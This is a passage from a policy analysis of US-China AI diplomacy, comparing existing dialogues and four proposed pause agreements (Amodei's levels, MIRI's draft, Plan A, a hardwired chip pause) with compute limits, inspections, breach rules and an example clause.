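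A reporting duty would also be a useful step towards a pause. Each government would have a team that received confidential information from AI companies and an agreed channel for passing some of it to the other government. But the channel depends on the country with the problem choosing to report it, and a government secretly training a forbidden model would have no reason to do so. Its rival could use the channel to demand an explanation, but would need inspections to check the answer.

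VOA also quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He believes the dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the November talks to go further. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could help the two countries agree on what counts as dangerous, but it would not reveal whether either was training a new model.

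The day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This appears to extend the Peru understanding from nuclear weapons to other military operations, but the public details come mainly from Bessent. In Xinhua's more general wording, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

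*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Monitoring would be extremely difficult, because a person who approves an AI's recommendation without reading it still counts as involved. The understanding also restricts only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply and still develop new models as fast as they could.

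The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

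### How could the dialogue prepare for verification?

IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write guidelines with Chinese officials for managing the risks of rapid AI progress, and to prepare ways to verify that each side is following agreed rules. The aim is to have verification ready in case the two governments need it, so neither would have to promise a slowdown before preparations began.

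The slowdown IFP describes is narrower than a pause. Governments would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move staff and compute to safety research or to serving customers. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. Because the thresholds would apply to research, inspectors would have to check research as well as training.

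The guidelines and inspections would have to be developed together. Engineers can't design a test for "dangerous automated research" until officials define it, and officials might choose a definition that no available test can check. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods could contribute to the guidelines, but it does not cover inspections.

IFP also wants the United States to do much of the technical work at home. The Commerce Department's testing centre would get at least $84 million a year, more than five times its current budget, and would lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would build a data centre designed for verification from the start and set up hardware for researchers to test. American delegates could then show their Chinese counterparts working equipment. China would be more likely to trust the equipment if Chinese engineers had joined the dialogue early enough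 to change the design.

The same report makes seven recommendations for extending the American lead, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Chinese state media objected to this combination in Amodei's plan, so Beijing might see a request to prepare inspections as part of the same strategy. The talks could start anyway, because preparing a test commits neither country to accepting it.

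### What have unofficial talks achieved?

Scientists have agreed on more than governments have. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior researchers from China, North America and Europe. In Beijing in March 2024, participants called for several red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule would prohibit the most dangerous form of recursive self-improvement but would allow rapid automated research if people approved each step.

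Participants at a meeting in Venice that September asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification, so that countries could check one another's claims about safety. The Shanghai statement that Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton joined in July 2025 came from the same series of meetings. The scientists signed as individuals and could not commit a government or a company. Their statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what to prohibit, but they do not show whether Beijing or Washington would accept the inspections.

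The Safe AI Forum has since turned to practical details in its verification paper, in which Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust. The paper has authors from China and the West, so it is a small example of such joint research.

Other unofficial talks include people closer to government. Participants in a digital economy dialogue agreed in October 2025 that AI poses systemic risks no country can handle alone, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes the Beijing meeting as a channel between formal diplomacy and private exchanges. Such meetings let officials hear an idea without having to accept or reject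 it in public.

They may also have helped restart the official talks. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the government dialogue at Davos in January; the next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The two presidents agreed to the dialogue in May, though nobody has shown that these appeals influenced them.

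### Which gap does no arrangement fill?

The five tests give the following results:

| Arrangement | Both countries in it? | Reaches companies? | Limits development? | Can inspect? | Consequence of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies from both | Yes, but few Chinese ones | Yes, at thresholds each company sets | No | Criticism only |
| AI summits | Yes, though they often sign different texts | Only through voluntary pledges | No | No | No |
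| Network of national institutes | United States only | Through voluntary testing | No | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yes, but Washington opposed the panel | No | No | No | No |
| WAICO | China only | No | No | No | No |
| Understandings on nuclear and military decisions | Yes | No | No, only military use | No | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Only if governments make companies report | No | No | No |
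| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from both | No | Only recommends it | No | No |

None of these arrangements would let one country check whether a company in the other had stopped training, and adding members would not change that. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other leading developer signed the Seoul commitments, each would still set its own threshold and report on itself. If the United States joined WAICO, it would gain a seat in the organisation but no right to visit Chinese data centres.

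The official talks include the two governments that could order inspections, and the Seoul commitments include some of the companies that inspectors would visit, but no existing body connects these governments and companies. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that AI is harder to negotiate than nuclear weapons because competing private companies drive American development, so more people have to be involved. A government delegation could agree to a limit without knowing whether companies could measure it or how much of their ordinary business it would stop.

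Even if both governments wanted to build the missing connection, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that it would take at least one or two years of work. It describes the likely result as a mixture of expert exchanges, political oversight and limited confidence-building measures. The measures would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might later cover recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

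## Which agreements have been proposed, and how would they bring Chinese developers in?

Under four prominent proposals, the Chinese government would make an agreement with the United States and then bind its own companies to it. The proposals come from Dario Amodei, MIRI, the AI Futures Project and a group of university researchers who want a "hardwired" pause. They range from a ban on a few dangerous uses of AI to a halt that could last for decades. The limit itself would be the hardest term to negotiate, because freezing today's models would preserve the American lead, and the United States would lose that lead under any limit that let Chinese developers catch up.

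### Amodei's four levels

The proposal in Amodei's first pacing essay would require the least of China at the start, because the two governments could stop at any of four levels: a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and full pacing or a pause.

A developer in Hangzhou would give up almost nothing at the first level. At the second, it would have to hold back new models until they passed the required tests, and inspectors could check this remotely. The third level would restrict how the developer used AI agents in its own research, which is much harder to check. The fourth would limit its training. The levels that would do most to prevent a loss of control would therefore require giving inspectors the most access.

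Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits first, and democratic governments to approach authoritarian ones afterwards, although he says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. His plan would also preserve the American lead, so American companies could speed up again while still ahead if China cheated, but China would be joining a plan designed to keep it behind.

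According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before going further. Somebody would have to judge that evidence, and the US and Chinese governments could easily disagree about it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

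*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest agreement. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek could keep running its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but could not train another model on that scale.

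Governments would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, except for groups of up to 16 H100s. Running at 40% of capacity, a group of 16 would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and identify five kinds of hardware restriction, including caps on chip production and limits on cloud access for countries that stay out. MIRI's proposal is the only one with all five.

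The United States and China would join first, as founding members of the council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer security and access to AI infrastructure to other countries that joined, and use sanctions and visa bans to pressure reluctant ones. If necessary, it would disrupt projects heading for superintelligence.

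These penalties would work better against a small country than against China, which would sit on the council that must approve them. But China would gain more from this design than from Amodei's. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", and China would have a say in when larger training runs could resume.

### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*, would let Chinese developers keep improving their models for several years before pausing. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. In Gan's summary of the terms, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

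Under the proposal in *Introducing Plan A*, companies would have to develop AI in the open until the pause. The two governments would move almost all AI chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", and each would admit the other's auditors. Companies could train models only in audited clusters and would publish their research. Chinese developers would lose the privacy of their training code and data, but they could read what OpenAI and Anthropic had learned. This exchange should help Chinese companies more than American ones because they are behind. China's other gains would depend on how much AI increased economic growth. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the scenario overly optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

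If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the chips that the violator had installed since the deal began. One method is a kill switch that the rival controls. Another is for each country to build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The rival could then destroy the data centres without attacking its opponent's territory. Both countries would find it hard to give a rival that power, but in return China would gain a hold over American computing power that it doesn't have today.

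### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building a pause into AI chips. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by three of them (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) that Mint ran in English, explains how this would work. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, some with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Owners would gradually retire their old chips as the new ones arrived.

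Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict operations that training needs. They could also block any model that had not passed safety tests. AI agents couldn't use the chips to train a successor, which would prevent recursive self-improvement that depends on new training.

The chip supply chain makes the pause easier to enforce. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm. China can build the second-best type of machine but still needs foreign components. China also has leverage over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could help enforce the pause as well as comply with it.

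China would give up the chips it is developing as a way around American controls. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on its own chips. But Washington might be more willing to sell China chips that could not train a frontier model. Those sales would be valuable to Chinese companies, which now face what the Shanghai investor Bob Chen calls a "total lockdown" in the short term.

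The four designs compare as follows:

| | Amodei's levels | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins first** | Companies in democracies, then governments | United States and China | United States and China | United States and China for the full ten years |
| **What China gives up** | Little at first, later speed | Large training runs and some research | Secrecy, and sole control of new chips | New training chips |
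| **What China might gain** | Safer American models | A council seat and an end to the American lead | Published research and continued growth | Easier access to inference chips |
| **What inspectors check** | Uses, releases, research or training | Chips, training and research | Chips, audited clusters and published research | Chip factories and old chips |
| **Answer to a breach** | American companies speed up while ahead | Sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of new chips | The deal collapses and both lose its benefits |
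| **How it ends** | Developers pass safety checkpoints | Superintelligence can be built safely | Restart in 2040 | After about a decade |

### How would one limit affect a leader and a follower?

A single limit can have opposite effects on the two countries, depending on where it is set. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, according to Fithian. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of capacity for 150 days, the total would be

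100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 150 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The real figure is probably higher, because OpenAI's chips are likely faster than that. No Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by October 2026, so a limit at that level would force OpenAI to shrink its training runs while Chinese developers could keep enlarging theirs.

| Limit | American leaders | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may surpass its own best model | Stop, still ahead | Stop, still behind |
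| 10²⁶ FLOP per training run | Have to use smaller runs | Can keep growing up to the limit |
| 10²⁴ FLOP per training run | Stop | Stop |
| 15% of compute for research on capabilities | Slow down, with far more compute left for research | Slow down |

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to pause frontier training in both countries, but American companies would keep the best existing models and many more chips to run them on. Better algorithms would also let developers train stronger models within the limit, so the limit would have to fall over time to maintain the pause.

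The 15% cap on capabilities research comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and an independent auditor to check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, and they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Because the cap is a percentage, an American company with 16 times as much compute as a Chinese one could still use 2.4 times the Chinese company's entire stock for research.

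Letting China catch up to a shared ceiling would be fairer, but it would make cheating more dangerous. A country that starts level with its rival needs less time to gain a lead than one that starts six months behind. Under the assumptions of his main example, Gan finds that an agreement between equals can hold only if a secret advance must create a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive. The United States would therefore have a reason to refuse equality even if it did not want to dominate.

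One way to treat a country that is behind is to give it a lower limit, as the Washington Naval Treaty did in 1922. It let Japan keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States kept. Japan signed but came to resent the ratio. In 1934 it gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later. An unequal limit can therefore last for over a decade, though the country with the smaller share may leave once it feels strong enough.

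The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change, and China joined the next year. In an AI pause, extra time would be dangerous because it would let the country that is behind catch up. Compensation looks more promising. The United States could offer Chinese companies chips for running existing models, which would help them serve customers without helping them train new models, provided that inspectors could check how the companies used the chips.

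### What should happen when somebody cheats or wants to leave?

A weakness of the hardwired pause is that a right to restart protects a country only if it still has chips to restart with. By the eighth year, an honest country might have retired almost all its training chips, while a country that cheated could have hidden 100,000. The honest country would need years to rebuild. Eichengreen and colleagues accept in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough enough census of existing chips.

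Keeping training chips creates a different problem, because companies could make up lost progress very quickly once the pause ended. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause and about 1,000 times as much after five years. A pause that lets compute grow therefore needs rules for a gradual restart. The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem, since its new chips would not be much use for training.

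Notice periods can also help a cheater. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* bases its main argument against a similar AI treaty on the nuclear treaty's record. That record is a good reason to write stricter exit terms, but it doesn't show that every agreement would fail.

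The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which would give other countries time to respond. An AI agreement could likewise base its limits on how long a secret project would need to build a banned system, and tighten them as chips and algorithms improved. But the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 under a new president, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. A new government could also abandon an AI agreement, however well its limits were designed.

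Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that the United States unilaterally pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate for Plan A or MIRI's design. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Beijing would know that the offer was temporary, which might encourage it to negotiate, but it might also wait, since it would be catching up in the meantime.

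### A clause that could cover Chinese developers

The example below combines parts of these designs into an order that each government could give its own companies. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Who is covered.** Any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, or whose best model is at least as capable as the world's best was 12 months before signing.
2. **Entry.** The pause starts on the day that both governments have issued the order to their named companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China. From signing onwards, none of them may publish weights more capable than those already public.
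3. **Limit.** For six months, no covered developer may spend more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total on training or improving any one model, or more than 15% of its compute on capabilities research.
4. **Compensation.** Washington licenses covered Chinese developers to rent chips for inference in inspected data centres abroad.
5. **Checks.** By day 30, developers declare their chips and admit paired inspection teams. By day 60, the teams check a random sample of chips and install power meters. By day 120, they start repeating samples of recorded work. If either country misses a deadline, the other may leave.
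6. **Breach.** A government that suspects cheating receives a written answer within seven days and a visit within 14. If it is still unsatisfied on day 30, its companies may restart. If the other government refuses the visit, they may restart at once.
7. **Review.** The governments meet in the fifth month. The pause ends after six months unless both renew it, and each renewal requires inspectors to find cheating faster.
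8. **Restart.** When the pause ends, developers give both governments 30 days' notice of their first training run above the limit.

The capability test is there because a compute test alone could miss the Chinese companies. Chinese models are six or seven months behind, so a 12-month margin should include the leading ones. The comparison date has to stay fixed. If it moved forward during a pause, after a year developers would have to match the current American leader to be covered, and most Chinese companies would not be.

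Naming the companies avoids an argument about which ones are "near the frontier", and a shared start date means nobody has to stop first. The ban on publishing the weights of stronger models prevents a last-minute release before the pause.

Washington could offer the compensation quickly. The Korea Times reports that in November Washington began to require licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Officials could grant these licences during a pause and withdraw them after a breach. China would get something it wants now, and Washington would not have to lift its controls on chip exports.

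The first checks rely on people because the technical equipment isn't ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", which would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and let them read staff messages and work logs. These inspections could begin without years of engineering, but they would expose the secrets that both governments most want to keep. The example clause therefore gives inspectors narrower access and adds technical checks later.

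Suppose inspectors in Hangzhou find in the third month that 300 chips are missing. The developer has a week to explain and might produce repair records. If the US government doubts the records, a team visits within 14 days. American companies could restart a month after the first complaint. That month would be a small part of the response window, which is about 11 months in Gan's example. The window shrinks as compute grows, so each renewal requires faster detection.

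Under the clause, each government decides whether to accept an explanation, with no neutral judge, so a government that wanted to leave could treat a clerical error as a breach. A joint panel could review disputes, but if its decisions needed both countries' votes, a country that was cheating could block them. The pause's short term limits the damage, since a government that has lost interest can let the pause lapse.

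### What are the main objections?

Chinese critics could object that the example clause, like any freeze, leaves American companies in front. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks a related question about Amodei's approach: how would China react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants? Supporters of a strict pause can reply that it stops the leader from using its advantage to build superintelligence, the outcome a follower should fear most. MIRI's draft would even give up the American lead. This argument for a strict pause doesn't work for Amodei's plan, because he wants to preserve the lead. It is also incomplete for the other designs that halt training, since American companies would still have more computing power to run the models that everyone kept.

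Some sceptics worry more that a pause would reward whoever cheats. Fithian replies that advancing the frontier takes far too many chips to hide easily, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. At the speed in the calculation above, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the example clause's limit in about a month but need about four years to match Astra's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s would match Astra in five months. Inspectors can't rule out a secret site of that size, although it would contain 5–8% of China's estimated compute.

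A secret computing site would matter less under Plan A, because the declared projects would keep advancing until 2035. In one version of the plan, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world has 200 million. MIRI's design and the example clause lack that protection, so they depend more on finding hidden chips.

China could easily accept narrow deals, but they might achieve little. Neither a ban on using AI for biological weapons nor testing before release would slow recursive self-improvement. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. But Amodei says even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work.

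A treaty can't settle the disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe, but a narrow deal could still be a useful beginning. MIRI's draft includes a staged path to its full agreement, and Larsen and Dean see their one-year delay as time to arrange something more durable. Inspectors who had spent that year checking compute disclosures would be better prepared to verify a pause. The risk is that governments would stop at the first stage.

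A final objection is that whoever runs the agreement would gain enormous power. Scher and colleagues admit that their design creates some openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more. Its council would start with only two governments, and a small developing country might reasonably see this as two superpowers deciding what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues defend the council's size because fewer members could change the rules faster, which matters when the technology moves quickly.

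Plan A has no single global regulator; each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check its compliance. Public research would make it harder for a government to train an AI with secret loyalties. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on judgements of risk are more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent governments, because those judgements are subjective. Limits on FLOP are cruder but harder to manipulate. The hardwired pause could concentrate power in companies instead, since the makers of approved models would face no new competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues propose that governments regulate these companies to stop them exploiting that position. Most of the companies would be American, so Beijing would probably insist that the list of approved models include Chinese ones.
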